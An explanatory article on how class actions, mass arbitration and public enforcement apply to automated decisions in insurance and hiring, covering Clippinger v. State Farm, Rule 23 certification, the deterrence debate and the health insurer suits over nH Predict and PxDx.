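# Class actions, mass arbitration and consumer protection suits over automated decisions

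## How group lawsuits work and what counts as an automated decision

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In mass arbitration, hundreds or thousands of people file coordinated individual claims against one company before private arbitrators instead of a court. Consumers or a public authority can bring a consumer protection suit under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

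These procedures are older than the software that firms now use to judge insurance claims and job applications, but they are directly relevant to it. Unlike a clerk's mistake on a single claim, which harms one person, a faulty formula can harm everyone the firm applies it to, often by an amount too small for any of them to fight over. People dispute whether group lawsuits can make firms check such formulas before using them, and most of the relevant cases are American.

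### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, prediction or rule decides, or strongly shapes, how a firm treats a person. Suppose a health insurer is paying for a patient's nursing home stay after an operation. Software compares her with earlier patients of similar age and diagnosis and predicts that she will need 17 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 because of that prediction, the prediction has determined how long her stay is covered, whether or not she can walk by then.

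Hiring software often produces a match score. The personnel software company Workday offers tools that may score, rank or recommend candidates based on résumé data and the employer's preferences, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If an applicant scores low, a person may never read the application.

The system can use plain arithmetic and need not involve machine learning, the technique of fitting a program to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, described one such system in *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co* (2026). Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan was a total loss after an accident in May 2019, and her insurer, State Farm, owed her its "actual cash value". A database run by the company Audatex found four comparable vans advertised at $15,800 to $18,803. The software deducted between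 $790 and $940 from each price, about 5%, on the theory that most buyers haggle. It then adjusted for mileage and features and averaged the results to get $14,490, which State Farm paid. Clippinger objected only to the haggling deduction, arguing that online price comparison had left dealers no room to negotiate.

State Farm was the deployer here, the firm that uses the system on people, and Audatex was the vendor, the firm that builds or supplies it. A customer normally has a contract only with the deployer, but the vendor knows best how the system works and may supply it to many deployers. A suit against the vendor can therefore cover more people, but the vendor can reply that it decided nothing. Workday has argued roughly this in court, saying that its software cannot reject anybody unless the employer takes part.

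Deployers similarly reply that the software only advises. State Farm's claims handlers reviewed each Audatex report for accuracy, made any other adjustments they thought necessary, approved it and discussed it with the customer. Formally, a person set the value. But reviewers who are free to change the software's figure may still accept it every time, because their workload is heavy or because they have to explain any change. How often reviewers change the output is much better evidence of whether a decision was automated than their job title is, and usually only the firm has a record of it.

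### What plaintiffs have to prove

People who sue over an inaccurate formula must also show a legal wrong, such as breach of contract, deception or discrimination. State Farm had promised to pay actual cash value, and Clippinger sued for breach of contract, alleging that it paid less. A patient might sue for deception if an insurer advertised that doctors review every claim but software did most of the reviewing. Rejected job applicants usually allege discrimination. The important theory for them is disparate impact, which lets them show discrimination through unequal effects on a protected group, without proving that anyone intended those effects. This theory suits cases about software because there may be no motive to find.

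Say that a screening tool advances 20% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.67. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law on job discrimination, and under guidelines dating from 1978 the EEOC (2024) and other federal agencies have used a "four-fifths rule" for such ratios. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The tool in the example fails, and would have to advance 24% of the older applicants to reach the line. (Strictly, the example only borrows the arithmetic. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, and expressly leave out the age discrimination statute.)

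It is only a rule of thumb. With ten applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 30% differ by one person, which could easily be luck. With 100,000 in each group, rates of 27% and 30% give a ratio of 0.9, well above the threshold, though chance would almost never produce such a gap. Under the guidelines, a low ratio may not count if the samples are small, and a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal job discrimination statute, applies when the selection tool uses AI.

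A plaintiff needs more than a disparity in selection rates to win. Under Title VII, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In age cases, the employer has an easier defence, that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

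The four-fifths rule may not last. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC sent its withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Ogletree Deakins points out that this would remove the agency's method but not change the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, and the calculation would be the same.

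### Why people sue together

The haggling deduction took less than $1,000 off the value of Clippinger's van. Few people would sue over that amount, and few lawyers would take the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that when a defendant does a little harm to each of many people, a lawsuit often costs more than any one of them could recover.

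Lawyers for a class typically work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever they recover and nothing if they lose. Suppose the share is a quarter and each car owner lost $800. One claim would earn the lawyer $200. The proposed class in Clippinger's case covered 90,000 vehicles, so at $800 each the same share would be $18 million out of $72 million. (These are round numbers for illustration; the actual deductions varied from car to car.) The company being sued has to take seriously a claim that nobody would have brought on its own, so class actions could deter carelessness as well as compensate for it.

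The standard complaints about class actions follow from the same arithmetic. A firm that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning still faces an expected loss of $7.2 million, before legal costs, and may pay to settle a claim that deserved to fail. Each class member has too little at stake to monitor the lawyers, who bear the costs of the case and may prefer an early settlement with a good fee to a better result for the class.

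### From complaint to discovery

A class action begins with a complaint, which names the plaintiffs, describes the group they want to represent and sets out what the defendant did. Filing one costs little compared with the later stages. At this point the plaintiffs usually know little beyond what happened to them and what the firm has disclosed about its software.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation of law. The defendant may also argue that the plaintiffs lack standing, which in federal court requires a real injury traceable to the defendant, or that a federal statute preempts (displaces) their state-law claims. Winning the motion is the cheapest way for the defendant to end the case, and plaintiffs can lose the whole case at this stage without having seen any internal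 documents.

If the case survives, discovery starts. Each side must hand over relevant documents and data and answer questions under oath. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice. Plaintiffs may learn how the system works and how closely staff followed it. Their side also starts spending substantial sums, because their lawyers may have to advance the cost of experts who can interpret the data. The defendant has the larger burden of searching its files, and it risks finding evidence that strengthens this case or leads to another.

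### Certification under Rule 23

Until a judge certifies the class, the case belongs to the named plaintiffs alone. Certification is the court's decision that it may proceed for the whole group. In federal court the standard is Rule 23, printed in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021), and the plaintiffs must prove with evidence that they meet it. Rule 23(a) has four requirements:

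- Numerosity: the class is so large that joining every member as a party is impracticable. More than 40 people is generally enough.
- Commonality: there are "questions of law or fact common to the class".
- Typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the claims of the class.
- Adequacy: the named plaintiffs "will fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class".

Any group of people has some question in common, so a shared question alone does not establish commonality. The Sixth Circuit requires a question that has the same yes-or-no answer for every class member and that matters to at least one element of the legal claim. A class could not meet this test just by showing that all its members had an accident.

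The class must also fit one of the types in Rule 23(b). Most suits for money use 23(b)(3), the damages class. It also requires predominance, meaning that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones, and superiority, meaning that a class action is better than the other available ways of resolving the dispute. In Clippinger's case, the whole class shares the question of whether car buyers still haggle, but the value of each wrecked car would have to be decided separately, potentially 90,000 times. The judges voted 10 to 7 against certification in April 2026 for that reason. Members of a damages class must get the best notice practicable, including individual notice to those who can be identified with reasonable effort, and anyone may opt out. The judgment binds everyone who stays in, whether the class wins or loses.

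An injunction class under 23(b)(2) seeks an order that the defendant change its conduct. Here the plaintiffs must show that the defendant has treated the whole class in the same general way, which means one order would suit everybody. Civil rights cases are the usual example. Predominance and superiority drop out, notice is up to the judge, and members have no right under the rule to opt out. A class of this type could obtain an order to stop using a formula, but it is not a vehicle for getting each car owner $800. It also leaves the lawyers no pot of money to share, so their pay depends on a statute that awards fees or on an agreement with the defendant. (The remaining type, 23(b)(1), covers less common situations, such as many claimants on a fund too small to pay them all.)

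Certification matters more than any other ruling before trial. If the judge refuses it, the named plaintiffs may continue alone, but their claims are often not worth the cost of pursuing them. If the judge grants it, the firm faces the combined liability, which puts pressure on it to settle. The losing side has 14 days to ask the court of appeals to review the decision immediately, and the court may decline. If it accepts, the appeal can take years. Clippinger sued in 2020 and won certification in August 2023. A three-judge panel upheld that order in 2025, but the full court reversed it the following April. By then, no jury had considered whether the haggling deduction was accurate.

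### Summary judgment, settlement and trial

After discovery, either side may move for summary judgment, asking the judge to rule without a trial because the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. If the firm wins before the class is certified, the ruling binds only the named plaintiffs and another customer can file the same suit, whereas a win after certification binds every class member who did not opt out.

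Most class actions settle. At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers risk getting nothing for years of work, and the firm risks a public verdict and damages for everyone in the class. In a settlement, the firm pays to end the whole class's claims, the members get a smaller but certain sum, and the lawyers get paid. Usually no court rules on whether the software was at fault. Because absent members cannot bargain for themselves, the judge must hold a hearing and find the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers how the two sides negotiated, what a trial would have cost and risked, how the money will reach members, and how much goes to the lawyers. Members can object, and nobody may pay an objector to withdraw without the judge's approval.

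### Collective actions, arbitration and public suits

Age discrimination and wage claims under federal law follow a different procedure, the collective action, which covers only people who opt in. Courts commonly handle it in two steps. First, the plaintiffs must persuade the judge that they and the proposed members are "similarly situated". This is a low bar, and Davis Wright Tremaine says courts find it met almost routinely. The proposed members then receive notice and a chance to join. After discovery, the employer typically asks the judge to break up the group, and the judge examines much more closely whether the members are similar enough. People who ignore the notice keep their own claims but get nothing from the case. In a damages class, people who do nothing stay in, so a collective action over the same conduct may include far fewer of the people affected.

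Many people never reach either procedure because they have agreed to an arbitration clause, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Such a clause often comes with a class waiver, which forbids bringing claims as a group. Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual arbitration claims.

A state attorney general or a federal agency can avoid most of this because it sues in its own name, under a statute that authorizes the suit, without certifying a class, and it never signed the customers' arbitration clause. Depending on the statute, it may seek penalties and a change of practice as well as money for the people harmed. But those people cannot make it act, and its priorities shift with its leadership. The EEOC's enforcement plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, for example, moves the agency's attention from disparate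 impact to intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, a law firm's briefing for employers. A rejected applicant who suspects the software but has no evidence of intentional discrimination will probably need a private lawyer.

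## Three views of whether group lawsuits can discipline firms

There are three main views on whether a private lawsuit that wins money for the people affected also makes the firm and its competitors take more care with their software. Supporters of class actions see them as the main thing that makes it expensive to do a little harm to a lot of people. Critics, including much of American business, reply that class actions cost careful firms nearly as much as careless ones and mostly reward lawyers. Advocates of advance regulation think lawsuits come too late and miss harms that nobody notices, so they want regulators to license or audit risky systems.

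Supporters and critics of group lawsuits were arguing decades before most of the software that makes automated decisions existed. They mostly had overcharges, loans and share prices in mind, and some of their arguments apply to automated decisions better than others.

### Class actions as private law enforcement

In 1941 Harry Kalven and Maurice Rosenfield described the class suit as a "semi-public remedy" in the hands of private lawyers. Public agencies were small, and the prospect of a good fee would lead lawyers to do some of the agencies' work. Gilles and Friedman (2006) take this idea much further in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*. They argue that a rule about small-claims class actions should be judged only by whether it makes wrongdoers bear the social costs of their conduct, regardless of whether victims get paid. If an insurer takes $30 from each of a million customers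 and later has to give up $30 million, it has lost its reason for taking the money, even if the customers receive none of it.

Gilles and Friedman have reasons for this view, though it sounds callous. Most members of a consumer class don't know they have a claim until a notice arrives in the post. Fewer than 1% then opt out, although anyone who wanted to pursue the money themselves could do so. Gilles and Friedman also doubt that a seller would lose a single sale by taking away its customers' right to a share of a future settlement. So they don't mind that class action lawyers are self-interested, since a lawyer looking for a fee may find violations that no customer has complained about. They object to class waivers because the threat of a class action also protects other customers, and in their view no single customer has the right to sign that protection away.

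They limit the argument to small claims, often under $100 a person, and say that many employment cases fall outside it. That limit matters here because a patient who lost weeks of nursing care has good reason to want compensation, even if someone who lost a few hundred dollars on a wrecked car may not care about it.

Fitzpatrick (2019), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, defends class actions from the political right in *The Conservative Case for Class Actions*. Conservatives generally accept laws against fraud and breach of contract, he argues, so somebody has to enforce them. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Deregulation and Private Enforcement*, an essay based on the book, sorts the options by who enforces the law and when. He thinks the worst option is to make firms ask the government's permission first, because officials can never know enough about something new to decide how much of it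 to allow. That leaves lawsuits after the event, which he would rather have private lawyers bring because, in his view, they have better incentives and more resources than government lawyers, and special interests have less influence over them. He also argues that conservatives won't get far in shrinking federal agencies unless they offer another way of holding companies to account.

### What a firm can expect to pay

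Behind all this is a simple calculation. A company with a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit doesn't ignore it, according to Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*. It discounts the possible payment by half and counts the result as a cost of doing business. In a class action more things have to go wrong for the firm before it pays:

expected cost = chance of detection and suit × chance of certification × chance of payment × amount paid

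Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An insurer's software underpays 100,000 people by $300 each, gaining the insurer $30 million. There is a 25% chance that somebody notices and sues, a 50% chance that the judge then certifies the class, and an 80% chance that a certified case ends in a payment. Together, these give the insurer a 10% chance of paying. If the settlement is worth 20% of the losses, or $6 million, the expected cost is $600,000. That is two cents for every dollar gained, so an insurer that cared only about money would keep the software as it is.

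Better odds for the plaintiffs wouldn't deter the insurer on their own, because even a certain settlement would cost it only $6 million. At a 10% chance of paying, the settlement would have to be $300 million, ten times what the insurer took, for the expected cost to match the gain. Settlements aren't that large. Gilles and Friedman themselves believe class actions settle for significantly less than the harm done, and they worry more about deterring too little than too much.

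The settlement isn't the whole cost, though. The table adds four other items, again with invented figures.

| Item | Assumption | Added expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | $100 a person on top of the losses, settled at the same 20% | $0.2 million |
| Legal costs | $4 million whenever somebody sues | $1.0 million |
| Reputation | $10 million of lost business whenever somebody sues | $2.5 million |
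| Injunction | 10% chance of an order that ends $15 million of future gains | $1.5 million |

The expected cost rises nearly tenfold, from $0.6 million to $5.8 million, but is still far below the $45 million the insurer stands to gain in total.

Statutory damages are sums that a law fixes in advance, so nobody has to prove a loss. They add little here because the losses are already large. If the software took only $5 from each person, the same $100 would raise the expected settlement cost from $10,000 to $210,000. Fixed sums also make certification easier because the court needn't value each person's loss. The federal credit reporting statute allows $100 to $1,000 per violation. Gilles and Friedman say that companies fear class actions under it more than an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

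An injunction is better at stopping harm than at deterring it. The order takes away future gains, but the insurer keeps whatever it has already made, so it ends up no worse off than if it had never used the software. (Replacing the system may cost something.)

Reputation is the largest item in the table and the least reliable. Fitzpatrick cites a few studies in which reputational damage from litigation deterred firms more than the payments did. This deterrent depends on people being able to take their business elsewhere. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's screening software, and many American patients have whichever insurer their employer picked.

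The example is also a hard case, because the insurer profits from the error. An employer gains nothing when its software rejects good applicants by mistake. If that employer faced an expected cost of $4 million from lawsuits and bad publicity, it would spend $1 million on testing that removed most of the risk. So group suits should work much better against carelessness than against errors that profit the firm.

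### Evidence that firms respond

Critics have long argued that firms can't avoid class actions because they can't predict them. Linda Simard, a law professor at Suffolk University, asked the top lawyers of the Fortune 500 companies about this in a questionnaire, which Fitzpatrick describes. The lawyers reported a moderate or high ability to predict the suit more than 90% of the time for some kinds of class action, and 25% of the time for suits based on a novel legal theory. These are recollections, so hindsight may have inflated the figures. The lower figure is probably the better guide to automated decisions, where much of the law is unsettled. Some companies had also foreseen the suit and gone ahead anyway, as the insurer in the example would.

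Another objection is that the executives who choose a profitable shortcut may have left by the time the company pays for it. Fitzpatrick answers that companies can tie executives' pay to later results, and that executives who ignored delayed costs would ignore angry customers as well.

He counts five studies which found that the threat of class actions changes what companies do, and one which found the opposite. The oldest, from 1981, concerns white bread. It compared the markup on a loaf between 1965 and 1976 with the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, treating a high markup as a possible sign of price fixing. Until 1972 the budget made no difference, but after that a bigger budget went with lower prices. The study concluded that bakers feared private class actions rather than the government's fines, since the class actions settled for almost ten times as much. The government's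 budget still mattered, presumably because its investigations alerted the private lawyers.

The other four studies concern what companies tell their shareholders. Two found that some foreign companies disclosed less after a 2010 Supreme Court decision protected them from American securities class actions. Another found that companies at higher risk of a suit disclosed more, and that the gap narrowed once the securities regulator required the same disclosures from all companies. This is good evidence for class actions, but it also suggests that a rule can achieve the same result. The last found that after a suit over manipulated earnings, other companies in the same industry or region manipulated theirs less. The contrary study compared the United States with Canada and found more disclosure in Canada, where securities law is weaker. Fitzpatrick reasonably gives it less weight because countries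 differ in many other ways.

The white paper received funding from an endowment of the AAJ, the American trade association for plaintiffs' lawyers. The studies themselves appear to be sound enough evidence that large companies pay attention to class actions, but they are much weaker evidence about scoring software. Anyone can compare a company's public filings with later events, while outsiders rarely see a scoring formula, so the chance of detection is probably much lower.

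### Pressure to settle weak claims

The critics' best-known argument comes from *In the Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Incorporated* (Posner, 1995), an opinion by Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago. The case involved drug companies whose blood products had infected haemophiliacs with HIV. The companies faced about 300 lawsuits and had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Posner guessed that they might eventually lose 25 cases and pay $125 million, or $5 million a case. But the trial judge had certified a class action, which would let one jury decide for thousands of people at once whether the companies had been negligent. With 5,000 plaintiffs, the companies could owe $25 billion and go bankrupt. They would be under "intense pressure to settle" a case they would probably win, and if they settled, no higher court would review the certification. Posner called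 such deals "blackmail settlements", an earlier judge's term, and his court ordered the trial judge to undo the certification.

The companies' risk grew for two reasons. Part of the jump from $125 million is that more infected people would be making claims, which is not blackmail. The pressure to settle a weak case comes from deciding every claim in one trial. At a one-in-thirteen chance of losing, 5,000 separate trials would produce about 385 losses and cost about $1.9 billion. A single trial at the same odds has the same average cost, but the companies would pay either nothing or $25 billion.

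In *Posner and Class Actions*, Klerman points out that a company indifferent to risk would pay about the same to settle one class action as to settle all the individual suits, so Posner's argument depends on companies fearing large gambles. Klerman thinks the managers who decide whether to settle plausibly do fear them. The companies' record of 12 wins in 13 trials is also less impressive than it looks, because companies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. Lawyers for the patients told Klerman that companies had done this, for example in cases involving young children. The claims may therefore have been much stronger than Posner assumed.

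Klerman, however, argues that an inflated settlement can do harm as well as move money from one side to the other, because other firms see it and may become too cautious, raising their prices or withdrawing useful products. An employer might drop a screening tool that was fairer than its own recruiters if keeping the tool risked class actions and relying on the recruiters didn't.

Posner's argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 1995. His opinion was the main reason for the 1998 rule that lets a defendant ask to appeal certification immediately, and State Farm used such an appeal to get the class suing it thrown out. A big insurer that owes each customer a few hundred dollars is also unlikely to go bankrupt. A small vendor whose software scores applicants for thousands of employers is closer to the drug companies' position.

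Posner did not oppose class actions in general. In 2004 he upheld one for up to 17 million borrowers with claims of $15 to $30 each, on the ground that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". His test was whether people could realistically sue alone. That test is hard to apply to automated decisions. A job is worth a great deal to a rejected applicant, but proving that a score led to her rejection may be too expensive for her to sue alone.

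### Whether careful firms pay too

Andrew Pincus, a lawyer who defends companies, makes a different criticism, quoted on the legal news site Above the Law. He says companies know they may face class actions, but deterrence works only if they believe that obeying the law will keep them out of trouble. He thinks it won't, because courts almost never decide class actions on the merits.

The formula supports this point. A firm's incentive to be careful is the difference between what it would pay if careless and what it would pay if careful. The employer in the example has a 25% chance of facing a suit and an expected cost of $4 million. If testing its software only lowers that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to $3.2 million. That saves $0.8 million, so the $1 million testing programme no longer pays for itself. Bigger settlements for everybody would be a crude remedy, since they would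 also punish the firms that did test.

So a lot depends on how well courts weed out bad cases. Fitzpatrick says that few clearly meritless class actions now survive a motion to dismiss, perhaps five or ten a year at most. Gilles and Friedman add that defendants often win on early motions and at certification, so they usually fight weak claims rather than pay to settle them. Silver (2003), in *We're Scared to Death*, distinguishes four versions of the blackmail charge, some of them incompatible with one another, and rejects them all.

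Critics point to the settlement rate. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, a study by the courts' research centre found that nearly 90% of certified classes ended in settlement. But a company with a terrible case has even more reason to settle than one with a good case, so the figure is also consistent with the supporters' view that most certified cases have merit. That view is hard to check, because a judge can certify a class without deciding that its claim is sound, and few cases reach a verdict. Courts probably stop most of the obviously bad cases, but nobody has shown how well they handle the doubtful ones, which will often include disputes over whether a statistical model is accurate enough.

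### Individual remedies and lawyers' fees

Business groups also argue that an error in a formula doesn't prove that anyone lost money. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which two insurance associations joined, made this argument for State Farm in the Clippinger case. The policy promised the actual cash value of the car but didn't specify how to calculate it. Even if the haggling deduction was wrong, another part of the estimate might have been too high, so the customer might still have received the full value.

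The policy also provided for independent appraisers to value the particular car if there was a disagreement. Clippinger had used this procedure and received more than the software's figure. The Chamber argued that she had no loss left to recover. It warned that allowing her class would make the court "a magnet for meritless class-action litigation", with people suing whenever they found an isolated error in a company's usual calculations.

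An individual appeal can be a much better remedy than a class action for the person who uses it. A patient who needs another week in a nursing home needs an answer in days and can't wait five years for a class settlement. But individual appeals are a weak way to discipline a firm, because the company corrects the result for one car or one patient and keeps the same formula for everybody who didn't complain. Gilles (2024), in *Small Print, Big Impact*, her testimony to a Senate committee, argues that most people drop their claims when they can't bring them as a group.

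The complaint about lawyers is only partly right, because as a group they don't take most of the money that defendants pay in class actions. Fitzpatrick puts their share of the total at about 15%, and Gilles and Friedman cite a study of 1,120 cases in which fees and expenses together came to 18.4%. But each lawyer gets far more than any class member, and many members get nothing. An FTC study found that in the median consumer class action only 9% of members made a claim.

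If deterrence is the only goal, a low claims rate does no harm as long as the unclaimed money doesn't return to the defendant. A settlement that lets the company keep that money weakens deterrence because the company pays less.

*Classic Scholarship Class Action Cops* (2012), a legal blog post, discusses an article in which John Beisner and two colleagues challenge the idea of lawyers as law enforcers. They object to class actions that follow a government case, which they say push the total penalty past what the law intended and take over work that belongs to expert agencies. Gilles and Friedman reply that agencies set their penalties knowing that private suits will follow.

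### Checking systems before firms use them

Other writers agree that expert agencies should discipline firms, but want them to act before anyone gets hurt. Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argues that tort and criminal law will not be able to regulate complex algorithms adequately. He proposes a federal agency modelled on the one that approves new medicines. It would sort algorithms by how much harm they could do and keep the dangerous kinds off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, would require firms to get a licence for high-risk systems by first showing that the systems are accurate, secure, non-discriminatory and correctable. The firm would carry the burden of proof, which usually falls on the injured person in a lawsuit.

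The argument is strongest on the first factor in the formula, the chance that somebody notices the harm and sues. A customer can see that an insurer paid less than a car was worth, but a rejected applicant doesn't know her score or how other people did, and she may not know that software was involved. If the chance of a suit is 1% instead of 25%, the expected settlement cost in the original example falls from $600,000 to $24,000. Improvements in class action procedure do almost nothing about that, because they help only after somebody sues. An auditor who runs the same software on thousands of applications can find an unequal result without waiting for a complaint.

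The other problem is that group lawsuits are slow. Clippinger lost her van in 2019, and seven years later the courts were still deciding whether she could represent anyone else. A firm can replace its software several times in that period. Money paid at the end is also poor compensation for somebody who went without medical care or a home.

Fitzpatrick also reports the argument of economists such as Andrei Shleifer that judges lack the incentives and expertise to write the rules for a market. He doubts that government officials do any better, since they are more open to political pressure. He also objects that officials can't know enough about something new, but this objection is more persuasive for a new general-purpose technology than for a tool that does one defined job. For example, a regulator can ask how often a program's predictions about nursing home stays have been wrong without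 having to foresee the future of AI.

Advance approval, however, covers only the system, and much of the harm may come from how a firm uses it. A prediction of 17 days may be a good average and still do harm if staff treat it as a limit. Catching that requires someone to examine what happened after the system went into use, whether in a repeated audit or a lawsuit.

Public enforcement is a partial answer, and people across the political spectrum have at times preferred it to class actions. In the 1970s the Carter administration wanted to replace private class actions for small claims with government suits, and Senator Ted Kennedy sponsored the bill. Before the Supreme Court ruled on class waivers in *AT&T v. Concepcion* (2011), several conservative academics told it that agencies and state attorneys general could police the companies. A public enforcer can often demand documents before it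 sues, so it depends less on victims knowing what happened to them, but it still has to decide to investigate.

### Where the views part

Most people in this debate accept some lawsuits and some regulation but disagree about how much each can do. They differ on five questions, and there is evidence from actual cases on each.

- Grouping: if one system processed everyone, can they all sue together? Supporters see a single formula as an ideal common question. Critics expect the individual facts to swamp it, as they did for State Farm's customers. If the critics are right, the chance of certification is low and the expected cost with it.
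- Arbitration: how many claims do arbitration clauses keep out of court, and can mass arbitration replace the missing class actions? A firm that can opt out of group suits by changing its contract has little to fear from them.
- Access to evidence: do plaintiffs who get as far as discovery learn how the system works and how staff used it? Advocates of advance regulation doubt that plaintiffs will have enough to get that far. Supporters need discovery to turn a suspicion into a case that the firm would rather pay to end.
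- Effect on records: does the threat of a suit lead a firm to test its system and keep the results, or to avoid creating documents that could be used against it? If firms avoid creating them, litigation makes the next harm harder to detect.
- Effect on conduct: after a case ends, does the firm change the system, and do competitors who were never sued change theirs? Supporters predict both. Critics expect a payment and business as usual, or else a retreat from useful software by firms that had done nothing wrong.

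## Lawsuits over algorithms used to deny health insurance claims

In 2023, patients filed four proposed class actions against three large American health insurers, alleging that the insurers used software to deny claims a doctor should have evaluated. UnitedHealth and Humana each face one suit over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Cigna faces two suits over PxDx, which checks whether a treatment fits the patient's diagnosis.

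These lawsuits test whether group suits can discipline an insurer, but on narrower grounds than the patients wanted. Judges have dismissed several claims that challenged whether it was reasonable to use the software at all. Most of the remaining claims concern the insurers' written promises about who would make coverage decisions.

### How nH Predict and PxDx work

Post-acute care is the nursing or rehabilitation that a patient gets after a serious illness or operation, often in a nursing facility. Many older Americans get Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Their insurer decides before or during the stay whether to pay for it. If the insurer refuses, the patient has to pay or leave.

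nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for several insurers and has been part of UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The program compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. It then estimates how long she will stay, how much she will recover, how much therapy she will need and where she will probably go next, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

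UnitedHealth says that people make the decisions. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors. A coordinator can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director, who studies the patient's records and applies Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth says the medical directors don't rely on nH Predict. The company made the same argument when the suit began, and in a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesman described the tool as a guide for families and caregivers.

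Even on this account, the program could affect how long the insurer pays. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review a stay, though they make the final choice. If the program predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a medical director who never saw the prediction may end coverage a week earlier than if the review had been on day 24.

The plaintiffs, however, allege that UnitedHealth treated the estimate as the amount of care it would cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and that employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs.

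PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". A medical bill carries one code for the treatment and another for the patient's condition, and PxDx flags pairs that fail Cigna's pre-set criteria. For example, if a doctor bills for a blood test because of tiredness, but Cigna doesn't accept that reason for the test, the claim goes into a batch with other mismatched claims. A Cigna doctor can then deny hundreds or thousands of them together.

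The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs repeat these figures in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

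Cigna calls the ProPublica article misleading. In a statement quoted in the insurance trade press (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*), it said that PxDx covers common and relatively cheap treatments and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. It added that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. But if the doctor only confirms what PxDx produces, PxDx is in effect making the decision, whatever Cigna calls it.

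nH Predict makes a forecast, which can be right on average but badly wrong for an individual patient. If an error ends nursing care too early, the patient may get worse before anyone corrects it. PxDx applies a rule, so it makes mistakes when the rule leaves out a good reason for a treatment or when somebody enters the wrong code. These mistakes usually leave the patient with a bill.

### Why the contract claims against UnitedHealth survived

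The estate of Gene Lokken and other customers sued UnitedHealth in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on November 14, 2023, after losing coverage for post-acute care. Some paid for the care themselves and others went without, and the complaint alleges that some patients deteriorated or died as a result. They brought seven claims under state law, and UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss all of them. Tunheim ruled on the request in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

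UnitedHealth argued that the customers had to finish Medicare's appeals process before suing. The process has four levels: an independent review organisation, a second review by the same organisation, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. No plaintiff had completed all four. Judge Tunheim agreed that the requirement applied but excused the plaintiffs from it. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final level. He had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and if they were, practically nobody could finish the process.

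Preemption was a far bigger obstacle to these lawsuits. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans displace "any State law or regulation" about those plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, the Act displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress then removed that condition, so a state claim can now fail because it covers the same subject as a federal standard, even if the two agree.

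Federal rules already cover how a Medicare Advantage insurer should decide whether care is necessary. The insurer must consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. To rule on the claim that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, the court would have had to decide whether using nH Predict for those decisions was reasonable, which those rules cover. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California law failed for much the same reason, as did the unjust enrichment claim, which depended on which treatments UnitedHealth should have paid for.

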